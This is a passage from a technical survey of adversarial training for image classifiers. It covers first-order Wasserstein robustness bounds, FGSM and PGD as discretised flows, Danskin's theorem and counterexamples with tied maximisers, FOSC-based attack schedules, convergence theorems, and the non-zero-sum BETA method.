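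$$\mathbb{E}_P[g^\top\eta]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|g\|_*\|\eta\|\big]\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|g\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\eta\|^p\big)^{1/p}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|g\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

The first step uses the definition of the dual norm, the second uses Hölder's inequality, and the third uses the Wasserstein budget. All three hold with equality when the attacker moves each image in the direction that attains $\|g\|_*$, by a distance proportional to $\|g\|_*^{q-1}$.

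Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proved that this calculation gives the true rate of increase at radius zero. Bai and colleagues applied the result to classifiers. Writing $V(\varepsilon)$ for the largest expected loss over the $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, they state

$$V(\varepsilon)=V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

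Here $o(\varepsilon)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The perturbation that achieves this value, up to another such remainder, is

$$x\;\mapsto\;x+\varepsilon\,h(g)\left(\frac{\|g\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1},$$

where $h(g)$ is the direction of length 1 with $h(g)^\top g=\|g\|_*$. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $h(g)$ is the vector of gradient signs. In the $\ell_2$ norm it is $g/\|g\|_2$.

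Suppose there are two equally likely images with gradient norms 7 and 1, a $W_2$ ball and a radius of 0.1. With $p=q=2$,

$$\Upsilon=\sqrt{\frac{49+1}{2}}=5.$$

The first image moves by $0.1\times7/5=0.14$ and the second by $0.1\times1/5=0.02$. The root mean square of these distances is 0.1, so the attacker has used the whole budget. The losses rise by $7\times0.14=0.98$ and $1\times0.02=0.02$, a mean gain of 0.5. A pointwise attacker who moves both images by 0.1 raises the losses by 0.7 and 0.1, a mean gain of 0.4. As $p$ approaches 1, the optimal moves approach 0.2 and 0, and the mean gain approaches 0.7.

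The theorem excludes $p=1$. With a budget of $\varepsilon^p$, an attacker can move a mass of at most $\varepsilon^p/D^p$ over a fixed distance $D$. For $p>1$ the resulting gain is of order $\varepsilon^p$, which is negligible next to $\varepsilon$, so only local moves matter and the gradient describes them. For $p=1$ the gain from distant moves is also of order $\varepsilon$, and the gradient at the image gives no information about the loss at a distant point.

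Bartl and colleagues' own conditions also exclude FGSM. They require $1<p<\infty$ and a strictly convex norm on the gradients, whereas FGSM has $p=\infty$ and measures gradients in the $\ell_1$ norm, which is not strictly convex. Bai and colleagues assume a Lipschitz loss and say that their version follows readily from the earlier theorem and its proof. A shorter argument works for FGSM. Wherever the loss is differentiable, the maximum loss over a small $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ equals $L+\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ plus a remainder of smaller order than $\varepsilon$. The Lipschitz condition bounds the gain per unit of radius, so we can average these expansions over the images by dominated convergence. The average of the maxima equals the $W_\infty$ DRO value, as Staib and Jegelka proved.

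Bartl and colleagues also require that the data put no mass on the boundary of the allowed space. If that space is $[0,1]^n$, real images violate this condition because they can contain fully black or white pixels. MNIST is an extreme case, since almost all its pixels are near black or white. The attacker can change a boundary pixel in only one direction, so $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ overstates the possible gain because it includes changes outside the allowed range.

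### Iterating the first-order solution

A multi-step attack recomputes the gradients after each move. Bai and colleagues use the optimal perturbation as its step:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon\left(x^t+\alpha\,h(g^t)\left(\frac{\|g^t\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}\right),$$

where $g^t$ is the gradient at the current image and $\alpha$ is the step size. They call the method W-PGD. For $p=\infty$ we have $q=1$, so the last factor is 1 and every image moves by the same distance. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm on pixels, $h$ is the sign function, and the rule is the PGD update. A single step with $\alpha=\varepsilon$ is FGSM. Keeping $p=\infty$ but using the $\ell_2$ norm gives the version of PGD that steps along the normalised gradient.

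For finite $p$, each image's movement depends on how steep the loss is at all the others, because the normalising constant $\Upsilon$ is an average over the whole dataset. The projection also acts on the whole set, rescaling every displacement by a common factor so that the total fits the budget. In principle, this requires solving an optimal transport problem between the original and perturbed sets. Bai and colleagues found that too computationally demanding, so they paired each image with its own perturbed version. The distance computed from any pairing is at least the true Wasserstein distance, so the perturbed set still lies inside the ball, though some of the budget may go unused.

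A first-order attacker with finite $p$ perturbs images with steep losses the most. Under cross-entropy, these include many images that the model already misclassifies, so W-PGD needs a different loss if it is meant to cause new errors.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on input gradients

Substituting the first-order formula for the inner maximum gives a training objective with no attacker in it:

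$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

For the usual pointwise $\ell_\infty$ attack, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient. Lyu et al. (2015) and Simon-Gabriel et al. (2019) derived such dual-norm penalties from pointwise attacks. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt studied the corresponding link between Wasserstein DRO and what they call variation regularisation.

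The parameter updates agree to first order too. FGSM training computes the gradient with respect to $\theta$ at the perturbed image while holding the perturbation fixed. Expanding that gradient around the clean image gives

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g),y\big)\approx\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_1.$$

The right-hand side is the update for the penalised objective. Holding the perturbation fixed introduces no error here, because a small change in the parameters does not change the signs of the gradient's entries unless one of them is zero.

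The gradient penalty and FGSM training diverge as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. The penalty measures the slope of the loss only at the clean image, while FGSM training evaluates the loss a distance $\varepsilon$ away, so it also depends on the curvature along one direction. PGD training responds to curvature along a path that bends. For small $\varepsilon$, all three push the model towards a loss that is flat around the training images. The loss can still rise steeply further out, so a small gradient penalty cannot by itself establish robustness at a fixed radius.

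Bartl and colleagues also analysed the case where the learner reoptimises the parameters for a given radius. To first order, the lowest achievable robust loss equals the ordinary minimum plus $\varepsilon$ times the smallest $\Upsilon$ among the parameter settings that reach that minimum. For a very small radius, the learner can therefore get almost the lowest possible robust loss by fitting the clean data first and then choosing the most robust of the equally good fits. The result assumes that optimal parameters exist for small radii and converge as the radius shrinks.

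For finite $p$ the penalty is awkward to train on, because the outer root applies to an average over the whole dataset, which can't be computed from a small batch. Bai and colleagues suggest reusing the value of $\Upsilon$ from the previous pass through the data. As an alternative, they describe training on images perturbed by the one-step Wasserstein attack, but they tested neither method.

### How curvature limits the approximation

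The remainder $o(\varepsilon)$ says nothing about any particular radius. A bound on curvature gives a number. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance:

$$\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x',y)-\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_1\le M\|x'-x\|_\infty.$$

Taylor's theorem then keeps the loss anywhere in the ball within $M\varepsilon^2/2$ of its linear approximation. The true maximum is therefore at most

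$$L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1+\tfrac12M\varepsilon^2,$$

while the loss at the FGSM point is at least

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\tfrac12M\varepsilon^2.$$

Subtracting shows that FGSM falls short of the maximum by at most $M\varepsilon^2$. The same argument applies to the one-step Wasserstein attack for any $p\ge2$, because the mean squared distance is then at most $\varepsilon^2$.

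Halving the radius divides the bound by four but only halves the first-order gain, which is why FGSM works well for small enough $\varepsilon$. At the radii in common use the bound is weak, largely because $M$ can grow with the number of pixels. If the loss curves by at most $\lambda$ per unit of Euclidean distance squared in every direction, converting between norms gives only $M\le n\lambda$. A CIFAR-10 image has $n=3072$ colour values, so at $\varepsilon=8/255$ the bound is

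$$n\lambda\varepsilon^2\approx3.0\,\lambda.$$

Even with a modest $\lambda=1$, the bound allows a shortfall of 3.0, which is more than the loss of 2.3 that a ten-class model gets by guessing uniformly. For MNIST, with $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the bound is about $71\lambda$.

The gradients of ReLU networks jump where a unit switches on or off, so no finite $M$ exists for a ball that contains such a boundary. Smoothing the units makes $M$ finite, but very large if they still closely approximate ReLU. $M$ also changes during training, and training on FGSM examples can itself destroy the linearity that FGSM relies on.

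Curvature can make FGSM overshoot the maximum, because the attack always uses the full radius. Suppose a one-dimensional loss at displacement $z$ is its clean value plus $z-5z^2$, and the radius is 0.2. The slope at the image is 1, so FGSM moves to $z=0.2$, where the gain is $0.2-0.2=0$. The maximum gain is 0.05, at $z=0.1$. The shortfall is therefore 0.05, well below the bound of 0.4.

### Iterated FGSM as a discretised flow

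Smaller steps would have found that peak. Weigand and colleagues describe the limit of ever smaller steps as a curve $u(t)$ that starts at the clean image and satisfies

$$u'(t)\in\underset{\|v\|_\infty\le1}{\arg\max}\;v^\top\nabla_xL(\theta,u(t),y),\qquad u(0)=x.$$

At every moment, the image moves with the velocity that raises the loss fastest, given that no pixel's speed may exceed 1. Euler's method, the standard way to approximate this path numerically, holds the velocity constant for a short time and then recomputes it. One Euler step of length $\varepsilon$ is FGSM, and many shorter steps are iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start.

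Along the curve the loss grows at the rate $\|\nabla_xL(\theta,u(t),y)\|_1$. After time $\varepsilon$ the total gain is

$$\int_0^\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL(\theta,u(t),y)\|_1\,dt,$$

where the linear formula has $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_1$. The flow uses the gradient norm all along the path, and FGSM uses only its initial value. In the one-dimensional example the curve moves at full speed to $z=0.1$ and stops there. Signed steps of 0.03 reach 0.09 and then alternate between 0.12 and 0.09, because a signed step does not shrink as the gradient does.

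Up to time $\varepsilon$, the speed limit keeps the curve inside the ball, so projection is not needed. Practical attacks run for longer. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps of $2/255$ add up to $14/255$ for a ball of radius $8/255$, so clipping matters. Weigand and colleagues prove that, in the $\ell_\infty$ case, taking a signed step and then clipping maximises the linearised loss over the points within both the step size and the ball. This holds because both limits restrict each pixel to an interval, so each pixel can be treated separately. They use this to extend the convergence result to any running time. With $\ell_2$ balls, stepping and then projecting can miss the best point in the overlap, so the proof does not apply.

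Even in the $\ell_\infty$ case, the theorem guarantees convergence only along some sequence of step sizes, because the steepest curve need not be unique. For example, if the loss depends only on the first pixel, the second pixel can change in any way within the speed limit without affecting how fast the loss increases.

The flow also has a version for distributions. Weigand and colleagues show that a distribution follows a steepest path under the $W_\infty$-type distance exactly when almost every image in it follows its own steepest path. The gradient dynamics therefore separate into individual images, as the exact maximum does. The theorems concern vanishing steps and a Lipschitz gradient, so they do not establish how close seven coarse steps on a ReLU network come to the flow.

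### The first-order estimate on CIFAR-10 classifiers

Bai and colleagues tested the approximation on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attacks. They converted the first-order loss into an estimate of accuracy. Let $A$ be the clean accuracy, $A_\varepsilon$ the worst-case accuracy, and $W$ the average loss on images that the model already misclassifies. Turning a correct image into an error raises its loss, on average, by the difference between $W$ and the average loss on correct images. A given rise in the total loss can therefore pay for only so many new errors. For small radii this gives

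$$\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\varepsilon\Upsilon}{W-V(0)}+o(\varepsilon).$$

They computed a second estimate by replacing $V(0)+\varepsilon\Upsilon$ with the actual loss after the one-step attack, and reported the lower estimate. The derivation assumes that attacks within a small budget rarely succeed. The accuracy after the one-step attack is an upper bound on the same ratio.

The following values are the shares of clean accuracy that remain under attack for Engstrom2019Robustness, a network listed on RobustBench with a clean accuracy of 87.0%. The reference attack is 50 steps of PGD with two different losses.

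| $\ell_\infty$ radius | First-order lower estimate | After 50-step PGD | After the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2/255$ | 90.3% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| $4/255$ | 78.9% | 83.0% | 85.6% |

Other networks gave similar results. At $2/255$, the lower estimate was typically one to three percentage points below the PGD figure, and the one-step attack's figure was usually no more than about a point above it. Both gaps generally widened at $4/255$. Since PGD gives only an upper bound on the true ratio, an estimate below the PGD figure could still be too high.

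The estimate failed at $8/255$, the standard radius. Bai and colleagues report that this radius is outside the linear range for most networks, that the first-order formula underestimates the worst-case loss there, and that some of the lower bounds exceeded the accuracy measured under AutoAttack. The estimate based on $\Upsilon$ falls linearly as the radius grows. Since it is at least 90.3% at $2/255$ for the network above, it must be at least 61% at $8/255$, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 56.6%. Bai and colleagues call their bounds certified in the introduction, but the theorem behind them is asymptotic, and they warn against using it outside the range of small attacks.

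An underestimate of this kind does not necessarily mean that the network is strongly nonlinear. In the logistic example, the score was linear, but the first-order estimate of the loss was still less than half the true maximum. Cross-entropy steepens as the correct label loses probability, which biases the first-order estimate downwards even when FGSM finds the right point.

The estimate is useful because it is fast. For a batch of 100 images on one wide residual network, AutoAttack took 401 seconds and the two bounds together took 0.55 seconds.

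Under the $W_2$ threat model the lower estimate was much looser, even at smaller radii. At $1/255$ with the $\ell_\infty$ norm on pixels, most networks kept 95 to 97% of their clean accuracy under W-PGD, while the lower estimates were about 2 to 20 percentage points below the W-PGD figures. Part of the gap may arise because the accuracy formula attributes every rise in loss to new errors. W-PGD may also have contributed by failing to find the worst distribution, but there was no stronger benchmark attack for this threat model to check this.

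## Whether the training update lowers the worst-case loss

The outer update holds the perturbed image fixed, so it can raise the worst-case loss even after an exact inner maximisation. This can happen when two perturbations tie for worst and require different changes to the model. Several theorems guarantee that training still makes progress, but they assume a loss with a single peak around each image, an extremely wide network or a very large population of simulated attackers. The networks people usually train do not meet these conditions.

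### Danskin's theorem

Write $v(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one training example, now as a function of the parameters. Suppose that $L$ is continuous and differentiable in $\theta$, and that its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $x'$. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the rate at which $v$ changes when the parameters move in a direction $\gamma$:

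$$D_\gamma v(\theta)=\max_{x'\in S^*(\theta)}\gamma^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x',y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers. If there is only one maximiser $x^*$, the formula reduces to $\nabla v(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*,y)$. The maximiser does shift as $\theta$ changes, but to first order the shift adds nothing to the loss, because $x^*$ was already the best point in the ball. The trainer can then hold the perturbation fixed without error.

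Mądry and colleagues claimed a stronger corollary, that at any maximiser, unique or not, a step against the parameter gradient lowers $v$ as long as that gradient is nonzero. This would justify training on whichever maximiser the attack reached. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample.

### Two perturbations that tie for worst

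Suppose two perturbed images, A and B, both reach the maximum loss, with parameter gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the losses change as follows.

| Update | Change at A | Change at B | Change in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\eta(1,2)$, against A's gradient | $-5\eta$ | $+3\eta$ | $+3\eta$ |
| $-\eta(1,-2)$, against B's gradient | $+3\eta$ | $-5\eta$ | $+3\eta$ |
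| $\eta(-1,0)$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ |

A smaller learning rate shrinks the increase but does not turn it into a decrease. Danskin's formula shows that $v$ rises along A's gradient. Where $v$ is smooth, moving the opposite way would lower it, but at a tie $v$ has a kink and can rise in both directions.

Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives an even simpler example in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with the attacker choosing $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst-case loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ maximises the loss. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is $1$ and the update moves $\theta$ away from $0$, where the worst-case loss is lowest.

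Under Danskin's conditions, $v$ is differentiable almost everywhere, so exact ties with conflicting gradients occur only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Near-ties cause the same problem for steps of ordinary size. If the losses at A and B are $\theta_1+2\theta_2$ and $\theta_1-2\theta_2$, then $v=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta=(0,\,0.01)$, A is the only maximiser, but a step against A's gradient lowers $v$ only if $\eta$ is below about 0.013. Training also tends to create near-ties, because it lowers the highest peak of the loss until another peak matches it.

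Cevher reports that attacks from different starting points ended at distinct perturbations whose losses clustered well above the clean loss. Mądry had found a similar pattern across restarts. This is good evidence that different perturbations can have nearly equal losses, but the update fails to lower the worst-case loss only if their parameter gradients also conflict. The distances between perturbations and their losses can't establish whether the gradients conflict.

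A step that raises the worst-case loss may do little lasting harm. If the same example starts at $(0,0)$ and the attack returns A, the update moves the parameters to $(-\eta,-2\eta)$, where the worst-case loss is $3\eta$. B is now the only maximiser, so the next update moves them to $(-2\eta,0)$, where the worst-case loss is $-2\eta$. Two steps of $\eta(-1,0)$ would have reached the same point. This zigzag is normal when the loss is convex in the parameters. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) points out that the gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of the worst-case loss, and subgradient methods with suitably shrinking steps converge even though single steps may raise the loss. Deep networks are not convex in their parameters, so this argument does not guarantee convergence for them.

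### A direction that accounts for several maximisers

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, DDi, which uses several adversarial examples per image. Let their parameter gradients be $g_1,\dots,g_M$. The direction of unit length that lowers the highest of the $M$ losses fastest is opposite to the shortest weighted average,

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^M\alpha_i g_i\Big\|_2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

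In the two-gradient example, the weights are one half each and the average is $(1,0)$, so the method finds the step that lowers both losses. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which describes the method for language models, notes that the set of maximisers can be infinite. A finite sample of them therefore only approximates the steepest direction.

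On CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster early in training. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the whole batch, so the loss on one image depends on how the attacker perturbs the others. PGD training still performed better with ReLU units and batch normalisation, the usual combination, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. Their counterexample refutes the original justification for PGD training, but their experiments give no reason to abandon it on standard architectures.

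Noise in the gradients can also make the outer update inefficient, even when its average direction is right. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, 2022) attributes slow progress to the larger and more variable gradients that adversarial training produces. Its proposed optimiser, ENGM, converges at a rate that does not depend on the gradient variance, and it improved a range of adversarial training methods on three image datasets.

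### Attacks that stop short of the maximum

PGD usually finds only a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore applied Danskin's theorem to a smaller region of the ball, in which the point PGD returns has the highest loss. Apart from the problem of ties, the argument works, but it shows only that the update lowers the worst-case loss within that region, and the loss may rise elsewhere in the ball.

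ReLU networks need a more general form of the theorem, because their loss is not differentiable everywhere in $\theta$. The version in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) requires at least one exact maximiser to produce a valid subgradient. At a suboptimal point, the parameter gradient can be zero, which stalls training even if a better update exists.

To measure how far an attack has got, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced the First-Order Stationary Condition, FOSC. For a perturbed image $x^t$ with input gradient $g=\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y)$, it is

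$$c(x^t)=\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}(x'-x^t)^\top g=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-(x^t-x)^\top g,$$

where the second form holds for an $\ell_\infty$ ball. This is the largest further gain that the linearised loss allows from the current point. For example, suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gradient is $(3,-4)$ and the attack has moved the two pixels by $(0.1,-0.05)$. Then $c=0.7-0.5=0.2$. The first pixel has reached its limit, and the second can still move by 0.05 along a slope of 4.

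The measure is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. Neither condition implies a global maximum. For the network described earlier, whose loss is flat around every training image, the measure is zero, its best possible value, before the attack takes its first step.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) interprets poor convergence, indicated by a high FOSC, as a sign of a rugged loss surface. It argues that, for a one-dimensional input and an attack with enough steps to reach the limit, a nonzero FOSC means the steps did not all point the same way.

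### How precise the attack must be early and late in training

Wang and colleagues first checked the measure on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. They sorted adversarial test images into 20 groups by FOSC and found that groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy. They then trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks had FOSC values concentrated near zero in the last epoch, although all the networks had almost the same distribution of training loss. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference at a step size of $\varepsilon/6$, where 12 steps can already cross the whole ball.

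PGD reached low FOSC values easily in the early epochs of training, but this had become harder by the middle. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM, which solves the inner maximisation less accurately, for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than with PGD throughout, and the share of examples with FOSC below 0.1 late in training rose from under 30% to above 35%.

They turned this into a schedule that stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold that declines to zero as training proceeds. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The last column uses PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the scores of the correct and wrong labels.

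| Network and training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer, standard PGD training | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Eight-layer, FOSC schedule | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide residual network, Mądry's training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide residual network, FOSC schedule | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

On the wide network, the gain was 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 points under the other loss, so the schedule may have improved resistance to the training attack more than worst-case accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that very hard examples at the start of training may interfere with learning useful features. If so, adversarial training does not work simply by minimising the worst-case loss as accurately as possible at every step.

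### A convergence theorem that needs concavity

Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on the whole training procedure. They assumed that the loss is strongly concave in the image throughout each ball, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. The loss then has exactly one maximiser in each ball.

If the attack reaches an FOSC of at most $\delta$, strong concavity places the returned image within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the maximiser. If the parameter gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the image, the error in the update is then at most $K\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$. Writing $F$ for the average worst-case loss over the training set, they obtain after $T$ updates

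$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2\big]\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{C\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2K^2\delta}{\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ is how far $F$ starts above its minimum, and $C$ is a smoothness constant. The first term vanishes with longer training, but the second remains because it depends only on the precision of the attack. Even with a perfect attack, the theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the minimum.

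The concavity assumption cannot hold for a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss. The network is linear on each of many small regions of image space, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex, so within each region the loss curves upwards or not at all. Wang and colleagues cite Sinha's work for the assumption, but the attacker's objective in that work includes a penalty proportional to the squared distance moved. For a smooth loss, a large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem concave, and Sinha's convergence theorem for penalised training relies on this. A fixed limit on the distance adds no curvature.

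### Very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, found a guarantee that needs neither concavity nor an accurate attack. Their argument draws on online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function at every step:

1. At each step the attack picks perturbed images, and these determine the loss function for the next update.
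2. If such losses are convex in the parameters, gradient descent does almost as well on average as any fixed parameter setting, whatever the sequence of losses.
3. Compare it with the most robust setting available. The perturbed images all lie in the allowed balls, so that setting's loss on them is at most its worst-case loss.
4. At some step, therefore, the attacked loss is at most the lowest achievable worst-case loss plus a small error.

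The convexity in step 2 holds approximately because a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters near its random starting point. The argument holds despite the zigzag between tied maximisers because it bounds an average over many steps.

For a ReLU network with $H$ layers, the theorem restricts the parameters to a small neighbourhood of their starting values, whose size is set by a number $R$. Reducing the error to $\tau$ requires a width of at least order $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$ and at least order $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Even with $R=1$, $H=2$ and $\tau=0.1$, the first bound is about $6.6\times10^{11}$ units per layer, before constant factors.

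The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. It would hold even for an attack that left every image unchanged, which would amount to ordinary training. Training with FGSM can therefore satisfy the theorem and still leave a network with no resistance to PGD, a failure that Mądry and colleagues observed at large $\varepsilon$. If the attack always found the worst-case perturbation, the theorem would also bound the worst-case loss.

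For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues dropped the restriction to a neighbourhood. They also proved that, if the function class of an infinitely wide network contains a robust classifier, some parameters close to the starting point have a worst-case loss near zero. Their existence results generally require a width exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) addressed this requirement and extended the analysis to ReLU networks without the projection step, but its guarantee also concerns the attack used in training.

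### Hardness in general and convergence with many particles

Min-max problems without special structure can be intractable. In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied smooth objectives that are neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser, under linear constraints. They proved that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete, so a solution always exists but no efficient algorithm for finding one is known. Their constraints may link the two players' choices, whereas in adversarial training the allowed perturbations do not depend on the model's parameters. The result also concerns the hardest problems in the class, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not show that training on photographs is hard.

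García Trillos and García Trillos avoid this difficulty by letting both players choose distributions. Each training image gets many perturbed copies, or particles, with adjustable weights. The copies move to increase the loss minus a penalty for movement, and those that achieve higher values of this objective gain weight. The learner's particles are the units of a two-layer network, and they move to reduce the loss. If the attacker splits an image's weight between two tied perturbations, the learner responds to a weighted average of their gradients, as in DDi's update.

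If the loss function is convex, the penalised objective is convex in the learner's distribution and concave in the attacker's. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the time-averaged distributions approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its own distribution. The learner's penalised worst-case loss is then close to its global minimum.

The theorem applies to the limit of infinitely many particles and assumes that both populations initially cover their whole domains, which the paper calls a strong assumption. This assumption is unnecessary for the attacker if the movement penalty is large enough and the activation and loss are smooth, but the learner's particles must still start spread out. The smoothness conditions allow sigmoid and squared ReLU units but not plain ReLU. A companion result shows that finite populations approach the limit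 over any fixed period as the number of particles grows, but it doesn't give the number needed. Covering the 3072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images would take an astronomical number of copies, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps one perturbed copy of each image.

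## Maximising the loss versus causing a misclassification

The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss can leave the predicted label unchanged, even when another allowed perturbation would change it. A better search does not fix this, because the attacker is maximising the wrong quantity.

Suppose there are three labels and the attacker can reach two points from an image.

| Point | True label | Rival | Third label | Loss | Prediction |
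|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true label, so the attacker picks A. The prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. At A, the other two labels have equal probability, and neither is more probable than the true label.

With $m$ labels, a correct prediction can have any loss up to $\log m$, and a wrong one can have any loss from $\log 2$ upwards. For ten classes, a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore be right or wrong. With two classes, the ranges meet only when the labels tie, so the loss maximiser causes an error whenever one is possible.

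The example is a smaller version of one in the 2024 paper by Alexander Robey, Cevher and others behind the talk on non-zero-sum training. In the paper's version, the loss at the harmless point rises without limit as the number of classes grows, while the loss at the harmful point stays near $\log 2$.

### An exact attack on a linear model that fails

Robey and colleagues also give an example with linear scores. The input is $(x_1,x_2)=(0,-1)$, and the three labels have scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The first label is correct and has a score of 1, while the other two have scores of 0. The attacker may move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.8.

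| What the attacker maximises | Perturbation | New scores | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $(0,\,0.8)$ | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.970 | Correct |
| Lead of the best wrong label | $(0.57,\,0.57)$ | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | Wrong |

Raising $x_1$ increases the third label's score and lowers the second's. Cross-entropy depends on the scores of both incorrect labels, and here it is highest when the attacker leaves $x_1$ unchanged and uses the whole budget to lower the true label's score. The attacker who seeks a misclassification instead targets one incorrect label and succeeds.

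### Different objectives for the attacker and the learner

Mądry's min-max problem is a zero-sum game, because the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the learner minimises. Robey and colleagues argue that only the learner should use cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error count, so minimising it limits the errors, but an attacker can increase it without causing a misclassification.

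They give the attacker the margin by which a wrong label leads the true one. With $s_j(x')$ for the score of label $j$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x^*,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad x^*\in\underset{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}{\arg\max}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[s_j(x')-s_y(x')\big].$$

This is a two-level problem, because the learner's loss depends on the solution to the attacker's separate problem. The model misclassifies $x^*$ if the largest margin is positive, and classifies every point in the ball correctly if it is negative. Unlike the error count, the margin has a useful gradient, so the attacker needs no surrogate.

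Robey and colleagues say that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" on the trained model's robustness. That is too strong if the inner maximisation is exact, because the $\log2$ bound on the worst-case error rate still holds. The two-level objective only tightens it:

$$\Pr[\text{error under attack}]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x^*,y)]}{\log2}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\big]}{\log2}.$$

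For a deep network the attacker cannot be sure of finding the largest margin either, so in practice both guarantees lapse.

With two classes, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy also maximises the wrong label's margin over the true label, because cross-entropy is an increasing function of that margin.

### BETA and robust overfitting

The algorithm that Robey and colleagues propose is called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. Training with it repeats three steps:

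1. For each wrong label, run projected gradient ascent on that label's margin.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin.
3. Update the parameters against the gradient of the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

On CIFAR-10 this requires nine searches per image, and training is considerably slower than with PGD. An appendix describes a smoothed variant that uses all nine perturbations and weights them by their margins. Two perturbations that tie for worst then influence the update equally, which addresses the problem behind Latorre's counterexample.

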